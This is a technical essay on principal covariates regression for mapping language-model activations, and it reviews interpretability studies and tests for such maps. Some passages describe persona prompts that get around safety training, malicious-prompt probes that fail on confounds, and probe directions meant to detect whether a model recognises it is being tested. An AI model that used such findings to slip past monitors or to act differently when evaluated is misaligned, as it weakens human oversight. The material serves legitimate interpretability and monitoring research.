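In linear PCovR, each axis has one set of weights for reading a position and one set of loadings that shows how activations typically change along it. A kernel coordinate has the form

t(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ)

plus a constant, where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. With the dot product as the kernel, the sum collapses to a single weight vector times x. With the Gaussian kernel it doesn't, and the direction in which t rises fastest is

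2γ Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)

This depends on x, so the direction that moves one prompt towards refusal on the map could be useless for another prompt, or even move it away from refusal. In the clarification example, raising x makes a question more likely if x is negative and less likely if x is positive, so no single vector could make a question more likely in both cases.

A researcher could recompute the direction for each prompt and follow it in small steps. But the Gaussian kernel approaches zero far from the training inputs, so any activation pushed far enough away appears at the same point on the map. The map would therefore not be useful for detecting abnormal activations of this kind.

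scikit-matter can also fit a linear regression from the map coordinates back to the original columns. Its documentation warns that the original features are not always recoverable, because the mapping between them and the kernel features isn't one-to-one. For activations, the regression would give one average direction per axis, which is a reasonable candidate for a steering vector. Unlike the loadings of a linear map, however, it comes with no guarantee that adding it moves a point one unit along its own axis and leaves the other coordinates alone.

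A good kernel map is also weaker evidence than a good linear map that the network itself computes a property, because a flexible kernel can compute the property from separate features in the activations even if the network never combines them. For most purposes, it therefore makes sense to start with a linear map and compare its held-out prediction loss with that of kernel ridge regression. If the kernel predicts much better, a later layer is worth trying before a curved map, because the relation may be linear there. A linear map at that layer would be easier to inspect and would provide a single direction to test by steering.

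## What maps of trained networks have shown

The most direct test of PCovR on features learned by neural networks comes from chemistry. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026) used it to map four networks that predict the energies of molecules and materials. No published study seems to have applied PCovR to a language model's activations, but several have used related methods.

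### Four networks that predict energies

Chemists use neural networks called interatomic potentials in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Each network takes the types and positions of the atoms in a structure. It computes a list of numbers for each atom and updates the list several times with information from neighbouring atoms. The final layers turn each atom's list into a contribution to the total energy. The atoms in a structure are therefore a little like the tokens in a prompt.

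The four networks have different architectures. They compute between 128 and 512 numbers per atom, and their developers trained them on between 96,000 and 569 million structures. Chorna and colleagues ran all four on the same 9,461 test structures, took the features just before the final energy readout, and combined the features of each structure's atoms into one row. They centred each network's features and divided them by a single number so that their total variance was one.

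The target was the cohesive energy per atom, which is roughly the energy that holds a structure together. It came from reference calculations, so all four maps had the same target. The maps were two-dimensional, with α = 0.5.

Chorna and colleagues added the prediction term to make the maps easier to compare. Training constrains a network's internal features only weakly. They point out that a network could in principle store the energy in one feature and fill the rest with unrelated information about the structure, so PCA maps of two equally accurate networks could look completely different. A shared target would, in their words, "gently enforce a degree of consistency".

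The first axis of a map at α = 0.5 is often close to a regression on the target, so the method itself may produce some of the resemblance between maps. The differences between the maps are therefore more informative than the similarities.

### Averages and higher moments

Chorna and colleagues drew the maps twice, using two ways to combine the features of individual atoms into features of a whole structure. The simpler way averages each feature over the atoms, as researchers often do with tokens. The other also records how the atoms' values vary around the average, using statistics called cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. Higher cumulants capture finer details, such as how heavy the tails are.

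For example, suppose one feature has the values 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one four-atom structure and 0, 0, 0 and 8 in another. Both average 2, but the second and third cumulants are both 0 for the first structure, and are 12 and 48 for the second. To give all the columns comparable scales, Chorna and colleagues took the square root of the second cumulant, the cube root of the third and so on, keeping the sign. With cumulants up to the eighth order, PET-MAD's 512 features became 4,096 columns.

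The maps from averages share a loose pattern in which structures from a few subsets of the data fall along a line and the other subsets scatter around it. The exact shape and the positions of the subsets vary between networks. With all eight cumulants, the line remains only in the map of UMA-S-1P1, and the four maps hardly align with each other.

This change probably comes mainly from the map's reconstruction term rather than the target, because the averages are still among the columns and regression should predict the energy about as well as before. A likely explanation is that training constrains the averages more than the spread around them. PET-MAD's last step is linear, so its predicted energy per atom depends only on the average of these features. Two networks could predict the same energy for every structure and still divide it among the atoms differently.

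Chorna and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't show PCA maps of the same features, so it's unclear how much consistency the prediction term added. The text also doesn't give the reconstruction or prediction loss of any map. For PET-MAD's averages, a low prediction loss would mostly show that the network predicts energy accurately, because its readout is a linear function of the same columns.

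For language models, the result suggests that averaging over tokens could make two models look more alike than they are. Adding cumulants could help, but it would worsen the problem of massive activations. In the earlier example of a 20-token prompt with one value of 8,000, the column's standard deviation would be about 1,700, more than four times its mean. Higher-order cumulants give even more weight to the extreme token.

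### Feature reconstruction errors

Most of the paper's evidence comes from two numerical measures that don't involve PCovR. The global feature reconstruction error measures how well a single linear map converts one network's features into another's. Chorna and colleagues fitted this map on about 257,000 atoms and computed the root mean squared error on 1,000 others. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and a value around 1 means the map does no better than predicting the average. This error depends on direction, because a network with richer features may reconstruct a simpler network's features better than the reverse.

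A single linear map misses curved relations between the two sets of features. The local feature reconstruction error accounts for them by fitting a separate linear map around each test atom, using only that atom's nearest neighbours in the first network's features. A low local error and a high global error suggest that the two networks hold similar information but arrange it differently.

Between different networks, the average global error was 0.66 and the average local error was 0.37. Each network's features have a total variance of one, so the squares of these errors are comparable to the losses in earlier sections. A linear map from one network's features therefore did not explain roughly 44% of the variance in another's, and the local maps did not explain roughly 14%.

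| Network used to reconstruct the others | Training structures | Features per atom | Average global error | Average local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 1.58 million | 144 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| PET-MAD | 0.096 million | 512 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| DPA-3.1 | 163 million | 240 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| UMA-S-1P1 | 569 million | 128 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

PET-MAD's features reconstructed those of the other models best, even though its training set was by far the smallest. The test structures came from the same collection as its training data, but it also did best on a separate dataset. Its width may have helped, because a regression on 512 columns has more predictors than one on 128.

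Networks with the same architecture were usually more alike than networks with different ones. Four versions of MACE, each trained on a different dataset, had average errors of 0.31 and 0.12. But changing what a network predicts could matter as much as changing its architecture. Chorna and colleagues compared PET-MAD, which predicts energy, with a nearly identical network trained on the same structures to predict the electronic density of states, which describes the energy levels available to electrons. The global error was 0.68 from PET-MAD to the density-of-states network and 0.56 in the opposite direction.

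For the structure-level features with eight cumulants, the average errors between the four networks rose to 0.87 and 0.83, which fits the divergence of the maps. Some of the rise may be statistical, because the regressions between structures had up to 4,096 input columns and fewer than 9,461 training rows, whereas those between atoms had at most 512 columns and about 257,000 rows. With so few rows, it would be harder to show that two networks held the same information, even if they did.

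### Layers, fine-tuning and training checkpoints

The comparison of layers also relies only on reconstruction errors. Chorna and colleagues compared last-layer features with "backbone" features, which the network computes after the atoms have exchanged information but before the final nonlinear layers. The average errors between different networks were 0.54 and 0.30 for backbone features, somewhat lower than for last-layer features.

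Within one network, the backbone seems to contain more information than the last layer. Across five versions of PET, the average global error was 0.19 for reconstructing the last layer from the backbone and 0.29 for the reverse. Chorna and colleagues suspect that PET's final layers discard information about a structure's orientation in space, which doesn't affect its energy. A map of the last layer wouldn't show whatever those layers discard, which is another reason to map several layers.

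The only other comparison using PCovR maps concerns fine-tuning. Chorna and colleagues adapted PET-MAD to lithium thiophosphate, a candidate material for solid-state batteries, using 4,088 structures. They trained either the whole network or only its final layers, and started those final layers from either their existing weights or random ones, giving four procedures. They also trained a network with the PET architecture from scratch on the same data.

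For the maps, they described each structure by the mean and standard deviation of its atoms' features, and again used cohesive energy as the target and α = 0.5. They fitted the axes on the broad test set and placed the battery structures on them. The maps of the original and fine-tuned networks looked similar, though the differences were slightly larger for the versions whose final layers had started from random weights.

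The reconstruction errors were consistent with the maps. The original and fine-tuned networks could reconstruct each other's features almost perfectly, while the network trained from scratch had moderate but clearly larger errors. The maps don't include that network, so they don't show how different an independently trained network would look. In two of the four procedures, only the final layers could change, which guarantees some similarity.

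The fine-tuned networks also behaved more like the original than their energy errors suggest. The original's root mean squared error on the battery material was 210 meV per atom, compared with 6–9 for the fine-tuned versions. But its mean absolute error was 208, so nearly every prediction was wrong by about the same amount. If the errors all had the same sign, subtracting a constant would reduce the original's error to about 27 meV per atom. The error in the predicted forces, which a constant energy offset doesn't affect, fell from 130 to 89–98 meV per ångström. The similar maps are therefore weak evidence that a large change in behaviour can leave a map largely unchanged.

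Chorna and colleagues measured how well the features at each training checkpoint reconstructed those of the finished network. Full fine-tuning brought both reconstruction errors below 0.01 within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The versions with new final layers needed more than 400 epochs, and their errors didn't fall steadily. In the network trained from scratch, the errors started high and were still 0.009 and 0.005 after 1,000 epochs. There are no PCovR maps of these checkpoints, so nobody has shown how such a map develops during training.

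### A supervised map of brain-scan features

Unlike Chorna and colleagues' maps, a medical study shows whether a target reveals something that PCA would miss, though it uses partial least squares instead of PCovR. In *Latent Representation Learning from 3D Brain MRI for Latent Analysis and Prediction*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to compress brain scans into 512 numbers, without giving it the patients' sex or brain tissue volumes. They then fitted PCA and partial least squares maps to these numbers and placed test scans on the maps.

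On the PCA maps, men and women overlapped almost completely. The first partial least squares axis separated them well, with an AUC of 0.86 for healthy people and 0.91 for people with multiple sclerosis. The AUC is the probability that the axis ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. For grey matter volume, the first supervised axis correlated with it at 0.82 in healthy people and 0.64 in patients, while the PCA maps showed little visible relation to it.

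The features therefore contained the information, but in directions that PCA ranked low. In the supervised maps for sex, the second axis separated the groups much less well than the first. A PCovR map could use that axis to show the largest remaining differences between brains.

### The assistant axis

The best-known recent map of language models comes from PCA. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's activations change when it plays a character. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response was in character.

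For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over every token of the accepted responses, with separate averages for full and partial role-play. This gave 377 to 463 rows, depending on the model. In a PCA of these rows, only 4 to 19 components were enough to capture 70% of the variance between roles.

The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble a typical AI assistant, such as evaluators and consultants. The model's default activations lie very close to the assistant end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average default activation minus the average activation for the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models.

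The three models agreed closely on this component, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two models' orderings of the roles along it. On the third component, the correlation was only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's version was almost unrelated to theirs. Chorna and colleagues' networks also shared a pattern in averaged features but differed when the features contained more detail. Lu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of responses as well as over tokens, which may partly explain the close agreement.

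PCA optimises reconstruction, but only of the differences between roles. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects what a response is about and how it is written. The assistant axis uses labels, since it contrasts default responses with role-play, but it is not calculated to predict a measured behaviour.

Lu and colleagues then combined the 275 roles with ten questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each one with 440 different harmful requests. The opening response's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. Steering models towards the assistant end also reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training.

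A correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 means that the axis explains 15% to 27% of the variance in the harm rate, which gives a prediction loss of 0.73 to 0.85. One reason the loss is this high is that harmless and harmful characters can be equally far from the assistant. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an angel and a demon lie at similar distances, but the demon leads to more harmful answers.

PCovR could use the harm rate as its target. X would hold the activations from the 2,750 opening responses, and Y would hold the share of the 440 requests that received a harmful answer. The harm rate would have little sampling noise, because a rate based on 440 answers has a standard error of at most about 2.4 percentage points if the answers are independent. One axis of the map would predict harm, and the other could still show the main differences between personas. An angel and a demon with similar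 positions on the assistant axis might then appear far apart. Each role has ten rows, so testing the map would require holding out whole roles.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies PCA to activations from sentences in two languages and keeps 150 principal components. It then uses the language labels to select the component with the largest difference between the languages relative to the spread within each. This gives a direction that has substantial variance and is also related to the target, which here is the language.

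But a single component can miss part of the difference. If four uncorrelated components each separate the languages by one standard deviation, the best direction combines all four and separates the languages by two, twice as far as the selected component. PCovR could use this direction because its axes don't have to be principal components.

### Curves of time and space

Both methods find straight directions, but a concept such as time may follow a curve through activation space. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, a method for finding such curves. An ordinary regression probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year a song came out, whereas the Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year a linear readout can predict best.

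It works in two stages. The first looks for a smooth function f of the concept z, and a set of weights w, that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)²

plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. The function must have a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The method then looks for another function that is uncorrelated with the previous ones, and continues in this way. The second stage regresses the activations on all these functions, which gives the directions that trace out the curve.

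Modell applied principal covariates regression to Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each set served as test data. For time, the most predictable function was almost identical to the year, so the usual probe had already found the main direction. For space, the most predictable function had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude.

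The remaining functions held further detail. After Modell rotated five time functions to make them easier to read, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. Many of the rotated space functions picked out individual states. Adding points on the time curve to the activations shifted the model's stated release dates towards chosen years. This worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from about layer 20 onwards, although the dates could still be read from the activations there.

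The Manifold Probe uses prediction first and then reconstruction. It chooses the functions by prediction alone, and the second stage reconstructs only the part of the activations that changes with the concept. The difference between songs and books, for example, would appear only to the extent that it is linked to their dates.

PCovR could show that other variation, and a researcher could combine the two methods by putting the learned functions into the columns of Y instead of the year alone. The map would still be linear in the activations, so it would keep its weights and loadings, but it could show a curve in time without a kernel. With several functions in Y, two dimensions might not be enough. Modell also warns that large models may need tens of thousands of examples, or a preliminary PCA, and a PCovR map with the same targets would probably have similar requirements.

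### Partial least squares and reduced-rank regression

The closest published design to a PCovR map of a language model is in Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked Llama 2 13B for facts such as a person's birth year or a town's population. The target was the model's numeric answer, whether or not it was correct. X held the activations at the last token of the person's or place's name, about three tenths of the way through the network, for 1,000 names per property.

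They used partial least squares because PCA can't take the model's answers into account. Seven components predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. The R² reached at least 0.79 for five of the six properties, but only 0.43 for elevation. Two or three dimensions generally gave 80% of the best achievable R², and two to six gave 95%. Regression on principal components needed many more dimensions. When the labels were shuffled, partial least squares found nothing predictive.

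Heinzerling and Inui also plotted, on the first two components, names they had not used in the fit. For every property except elevation, the values clearly increased in one direction across the plot. When they shifted activations along the components, the model's answers changed. For example, it gave later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper.

The paper reports how well the components predict but not how much of the activations they reconstruct, so the plots could leave out almost everything else about the people and places. PCovR would measure this and let the researcher give up some predictive accuracy for better reconstruction. Applying it here would be a natural first experiment because the names, targets and baselines already exist. For example, a map of birth years might show that the model encodes dates differently for athletes and for scientists.

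*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) uses partial least squares for a related purpose, finding subspaces in which language models compare numerical properties. More recent uses have mostly had other targets or other inputs:

- *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses partial least squares to predict people's brain responses from a GPT model's activations. It scales the features and chooses the number of components on training data alone, which a PCovR study should copy.
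- *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses one partial least squares component to relate changes in a model's weights to its reasoning accuracy at successive checkpoints. The target is a behaviour, but the rows describe checkpoints, not inputs. PCovR could add a second axis showing how else the weights changed, though with few checkpoints it would overfit easily.

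Reduced-rank regression is more common in neuroscience, where researchers use it to find a few dimensions through which one brain region predicts activity in another. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial, notes that the method still has an exact solution when a ridge penalty is added, which matters when there are few samples relative to the number of neurons. Paris and Finn used reduced-rank regression to predict brain activity from a language model. In both uses, the method predicts without trying to reconstruct its inputs. PCovR would add dimensions that show what else the inputs contain, including information unrelated to brain activity.

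Another method searches for the dimensions a model needs to produce its usual output. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) replaces the activations at a layer with their projection onto a small subspace, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts the subspace until the output probabilities match the original model's as closely as possible. It then measures how much of the model's task performance remains.

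This method has no reconstruction term, so it can discard any variation in the activations that doesn't affect the output. Its advantage over PCovR is that its fit includes the rest of the network. PCovR has an exact solution and would show the discarded variation, but it might keep dimensions that predict the output without affecting it.

### Why a reconstruction term can't replace the ridge penalty

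A study of linear probes suggests that, without a strong ridge penalty, PCovR's reconstruction term won't keep a map on directions that the network uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from 8,000 activations in Llama-2-7B. They compared an unpenalised probe, a ridge probe, and a direction trained only to change the model's answers.

To test a direction, they took two people born in different decades and replaced one person's position along it with the other's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its answer should move towards the other person's decade. The prediction errors below are measured on the data used in the fit and given as a share of the target's variance.

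| Direction | Variance of activations along it | Prediction error | Error after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.021 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 3.83 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 8.28 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The model's error is also 13.7 with no swap, so the unpenalised direction had essentially no effect. Its good predictions were also partly due to overfitting. In a separate fit, its error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on new data, while the ridge probe's error barely changed.

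The cause is the weakness described earlier for PCovR's covariance version, in which directions with tiny variance match the target by chance. Emneby and colleagues' best ridge penalty was 10,000, which shrinks the weight of a direction with a variance of 0.02 to less than 2% of its unpenalised value.

PCovR's reconstruction term doesn't suppress such directions, which still influence the map through the regression estimate Ŷ. Raising α could also pull the map towards the wrong direction. In Emneby and colleagues' data, the first principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, but the ridge probe largely ignored it. The first axis of a PCovR map with a large α would represent that component.

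A PCovR study on this model would therefore need to deal with the dominant component first and use a large penalty. If the activations were scaled to a total variance of one, Emneby and colleagues' penalty would be at most about 0.4, which is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than scikit-matter's default of 10⁻⁶. They chose their penalty based on the effect of the swaps, and a different penalty may predict best on new data.

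## Testing whether a map describes behaviour

Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised probe predicted birth years well, but swapping activations along its direction did not change the model's answers. A PCovR map can fail in the same way, and in several simpler ways that take less work to detect. Some tests need only activations the researcher has already collected, others need new prompts, and causal tests need interventions on the network, so it makes sense to run them in that order.

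### Held-out data

A supervised map can appear to show structure in the data used to fit it even when there is none. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) gave random labels to randomly scattered points and mapped them with the classification version of partial least squares. The two labels separated more clearly as the researchers increased the number of features from half the number of samples to 200 times as many. With at least twice as many features as samples, the method readily found a boundary that divided the labels perfectly. The cross-validated error stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 throughout, no better than chance.

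PCovR has the same problem. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 activation columns, unpenalised regression can fit even shuffled refusal scores exactly. Unless α is close to 1, the shuffled scores then largely determine the first axis, and the map shows a smooth gradient from low refusal to high.

If the 4,096 columns were independent and had equal variance, the prediction loss for shuffled scores would be 0 on the training prompts and about 1.32 on new ones, compared with 1 for guessing the average. The extra 0.32 is the variance of the map's predictions, roughly 1,000/(4,096 − 1,000 − 1), all of which is noise. A ridge penalty reduces this overfitting, but a weak one leaves most of it.

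A researcher should plot only the held-out prompts, or at least mark them differently from the training prompts, and report the losses for the held-out prompts alone. Near-duplicates should also stay on the same side of the split. If a dataset contains ten rewordings of each request, all ten should go into the same set. Otherwise the map can score well on a test prompt because it was fitted to other wordings of the same request.

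### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A held-out loss of 0.9 could reflect a weak relationship or luck. To tell which, a researcher can shuffle the rows of Y and repeat the whole procedure many times, recording the held-out loss each time. If none of 199 shuffles gives a loss as low as the real one, the chance of getting such a result when there is no relationship is about 1 in 200. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses ten shuffles and reports how much lower the real probe's error is than the shuffled control's, as a percentage of the control's error. With a real loss of 0.60 and an average shuffled loss of 1.05, that would be 43%.

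The whole procedure includes choosing the layer, since the best of thirty layers can look good by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined directions that other researchers had used to detect whether a model recognises a test. Each published score was the best over all layers. When Noël shuffled the labels used to define each direction and kept everything else the same, the new directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

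It also helps to draw one shuffled map with the same settings as the real one and compare the two side by side. If the training points look equally tidy on both, the tidiness comes from the method.

Interpretability researchers use a related check called a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

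| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy and lost most of its selectivity, which is another reason to try a linear map before a kernel one.

Unlike a plain shuffle, a control task assigns random labels consistently across the training and test sets. The word "run", for example, has the same random label in both, so a probe can get it right by recognising the word. The equivalent for refusal would be to give all prompts built from the same template the same random score. If the map predicts those scores on held-out prompts, it can also predict real refusal rates partly by recognising templates.

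*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both ideas. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a refusal map, a researcher could shuffle scores only among prompts of the same topic and similar length.

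A probe can have a high control score without being too flexible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe which looked selective by other measures still scored 74% on random parts of speech. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. Activations contain enough information to identify words, and probably templates too. The remedy is to hold out whole templates, since even a simpler probe could rely on recognising the template.

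### Baselines

A map's losses are hard to interpret without two reference points. PCA with the same number of dimensions gives the lowest reconstruction loss that any linear map can achieve on the training data. The ridge probe on all the activation columns shows how well a linear method can predict the target. The probe's loss is not a strict limit on held-out data, because a map with two coordinates can overfit less, as the toxicity map may have done.

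On the crystal data of Helfrecht and colleagues, the PCovR map recovered 77% as much of the variance in X as PCA did. The regression had a lower prediction loss than PCA, and the PCovR map achieved more than 99% of that reduction. Maps of different layers or models are easier to compare using these two percentages than using raw losses.

| Held-out prediction loss | Held-out reconstruction loss | Likely explanation |
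|---|---|---|
| Close to the probe's | Close to PCA's | A good map, unless PCA predicts equally well, in which case the target added nothing |
| Close to the probe's | Far above PCA's | The map is little more than a probe, and a larger α might help |
| Far above the probe's | Close to PCA's | α is too large, or the map has too few dimensions |
| Near 1, like the probe's | Any | The layer contains little linear information about the target |

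At small α, the PCovR map is also worth comparing with a plot of the probe's score against the first principal component of what the probe leaves out. If the two have the same losses, either will do.

### Stability

A map can pass all these tests and still arrange the prompts in a way that depends on which training prompts were sampled. To check this, a researcher can refit the map on perhaps a hundred random resamples of the training set and place the same held-out prompts on each version.

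The maps need aligning before a comparison, because the sign of each axis is arbitrary and two axes with similar eigenvalues can mix. If T holds the original coordinates and T′ the refitted ones, the best alignment is the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖T − T′R‖²

The orthogonal matrix R that brings T′R closest to T is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of T′ᵀT. Dividing the remaining squared distance by ‖T‖² gives a single measure of instability. If each map's columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, this measure is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated ones. The spread of each prompt's aligned positions is more useful for reading the plot, because two clusters whose spreads overlap may be one cluster.

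Alignment can't fix every difference. If the second and third eigenvalues are 0.015 and 0.014, they will change places in some resamples, and a two-dimensional plot will then show a different second axis. The losses will hardly change, but a reader would see a different picture, so the measure correctly counts this as instability.

Resampling prompts can also make a map look much more stable than it is. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and applied every pair to the same tasks. Directions from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the wording pair was the same, but the similarity between directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, changing only the wording for ordinary use reversed the correlation between detection score and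 model size, from +0.94 to −0.82.

Noël's directions were differences of means. PCovR's loadings match these at α = 0 when the target is yes-or-no, so a map of such a target could easily have the same weakness. The remedy is to write the prompts in several ways and refit the map with one wording left out at a time. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even on a generous assumption about how much the models really differ.

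### Confounds

Held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts share their incidental patterns. If the refused prompts in a dataset are mostly short commands and the answered ones are mostly long questions, a map of length or grammar will predict refusal on both the training and held-out prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, demonstrated this with probes for malicious prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but detected only 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless prompts,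 changing the grammar but not the meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

A simple check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without using the network's internal representations. If word counts predict the target as well as the map does, the dataset can't show that the map captures anything beyond word counts. Wang and colleagues' word-counting classifiers usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets. Noël found that word counts separated the classes in the standard test set for evaluation awareness with an AUC of 0.993, and did equally well on a refusal dataset. Prompt length alone gave AUCs of 0.60 and 0.80, respectively.

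Matched prompts provide a stronger test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs that share a task, style, length and topic, and differ only in the wording that signals a test or ordinary use. For a refusal map, two kinds of pair are useful:

- **Pairs that change the behaviour.** A small edit turns a refused request into an answered one, with the same length and grammar. The two points should lie far apart along the direction that predicts refusal.
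- **Pairs that change only the suspected confound.** The request becomes longer or moves to another topic, and the model refuses it as often as before. The two points should have nearly the same predicted refusal.

If the map follows length, the results will be reversed. The researcher has to run the model on every edited prompt, because the target is the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags a harmless question about killing a Python process. But if the model itself refuses that question, a refusal map should place it among the refusals.

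Activations can predict a target perfectly without encoding it separately. In an example from *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), an activation encodes only one token, but a linear probe can also predict a hidden variable in the process that generated the text, if the token is correlated with it. The paper therefore also runs the regression in the opposite direction, predicting activations from all the candidate variables together. A variable counts as encoded only if it explains something that no other single variable does. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the two directions decoding and encoding, and recommends using both.

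The same check works for a map. Regressing each coordinate on length, topic and refusal rate together shows how much refusal rate adds to the fit beyond the other two. If it adds nothing, the coordinate probably reflects length or topic.

### Intervening on the network

A map that has passed all the earlier tests predicts behaviour on new, carefully matched prompts, but the network may not use the information the map shows. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

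For an axis with weights w and loadings p, an activation x has the coordinate t = xw. A researcher reads this coordinate with the weights but changes it with the loadings, in one of three ways:

- **Steering** adds a multiple of the loadings, x′ = x + sp, which moves the point by s along the axis.
- **Ablation** removes the coordinate, x′ = x − tp, which moves the point to the average.
- **Swapping** gives the prompt another prompt's coordinate t₂, x′ = x + (t₂ − t)p. It keeps the coordinate within its natural range, so it is less likely to push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

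In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain why ablation should subtract the pattern rather than just project out the reading direction. Projecting out only the reading direction leaves a correlation with the concept that another linear probe can find. Subtracting tp leaves no linear trace of the coordinate in the training activations. This subtraction is the same operation as LEACE, an established method for erasing a concept from activations, with the map coordinate as the concept.

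When Fel and colleagues penalised Waterbirds classifiers for relying on the background, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 61% to 63% if the penalty used the reading direction, and above 94% if it used the difference of means.

Ablating an axis doesn't remove all the information about the target. In the two-feature example at α = 0.5, the map coordinate explains 86% of the target's variance, and after ablation a new probe could still predict the other 14%. Information can also survive in a nonlinear form. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at one layer of a vision model throughout training, a new linear probe at that layer performed close to chance, but a nonlinear one still identified the background with an AUC above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could identify it again.

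Several experiments show that a direction can be much better for prediction than for control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and events. A linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the difference-of-means direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Another direction that detected the difference, taken from the model's output weights, reduced invented answers only from about 70% to 40%.

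*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as requests for two different output formats. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases raised the steering score only from a baseline of 0.132 to 0.156. Steering along the average of four separate probe directions raised it to 0.530. In one setting with an apparent score of 0.276, 98% of the outputs were repetition loops, so researchers need to read the outputs as well as score them.

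*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains how a small step v changes the probability of words that express a concept. The change is the product of three factors: how much the step alters the model's output scores, how much room the concept's probability has to change, and how well the altered scores line up with the concept. In four language models, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. Difference-of-means directions altered the output 26% more than linear probes did. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved steering by 17% to 118% and worsened detection by only 3%. A researcher could apply the same restriction to activations before fitting PCovR, though nobody seems to have tried it.

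### Interpreting the results

A positive result needs controls. Galeone and colleagues compared their directions with 100 random ones of the same length and ten from irrelevant word pairs. In one experiment, adding a single direction always stopped the model from wrapping its output in code formatting, and none of the controls did. But that direction was the difference between the output weights for two possible opening tokens, and they added it in the last few layers. This is close to writing the first token directly, so the result reveals little about how the model normally decides whether to use code formatting.

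If steering along a map's loadings changes refusal much more than the controls do, and swapping changes it by about the amount the map predicts, the axis affects the behaviour. The model may have other ways of producing refusal, and may usually use one of them. A direction that steers well may also be poor at detecting a concept. Across 11 tasks, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that directions learned by two fine-tuning methods detected concepts only slightly better than random directions.

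Negative results are harder to interpret, because the network could use the information and the test still fail:

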